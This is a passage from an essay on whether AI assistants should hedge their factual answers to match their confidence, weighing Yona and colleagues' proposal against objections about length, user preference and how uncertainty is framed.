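Yona and colleagues make the broadest case for matching hedges to confidence. They propose that only a confident error should count as a hallucination, since a hedged error is a hypothesis that the reader can check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence in each, and 60 are right. To avoid every error, it would have to withhold all 100, including the 60 right ones. If it hedges, readers get the right answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong.

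Withholding doubtful answers also discards many correct ones, because models can't cleanly separate their errors from their right answers. Yona and colleagues report that confidence estimates usually reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation, reaching a 5% error rate meant losing about 28% of the right answers even at an AUROC of 0.85, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Faithful wording is a more modest goal because the model only has to express its own confidence, and it already has all the information it needs to do that.

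They compare the result to a good doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hunch, rather than for knowing everything. The comparison leaves out that a doctor's "I'm certain" earns trust because it usually turns out to be right. As Yona and colleagues define confidence, a model's "I'm confident" means only that it would probably give the same answer again. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, that kind of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.65. Yona and colleagues accept that some confident errors will remain, call them "honest mistakes", and look to better knowledge to reduce them. But a reader can't tell an honest mistake from a well-founded claim, so faithful wording is a sound basis for trust only on subjects where a model's consistent answers tend to be accurate.

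Hedged answers are longer, which is a practical objection to them, but most of the extra length comes from explaining the uncertainty rather than marking it. The marker-only Stonehenge answer has 40 words instead of 38, while the fuller version at the start, which also mentions the matched rock and calls the motive a guess, has 57. An assistant could give the markers by default and add the reasons when the user asks or the stakes are high.

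Another objection is that people dislike hedges, as the slight preference for unhedged text in rating data suggests. The 83% win rate for *MetaFaith* doesn't answer this objection, because the students judged how well answers conveyed confidence, not which assistant they would rather use. Yona and colleagues limit their proposal to factual claims, so it wouldn't require an assistant to hedge a poem or a story. A small study could offer ordinary users the same character with and without well-placed hedges in its factual answers for a few weeks and see which version they kept.

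A single scale of certainty may also be too simple. Yona and colleagues note that a model can be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge, and that these call for different phrases, such as "it depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall". An assistant that says "probably" in the same friendly way in both cases could express its confidence accurately and still leave the user unsure whether to rephrase the question or look the answer up.
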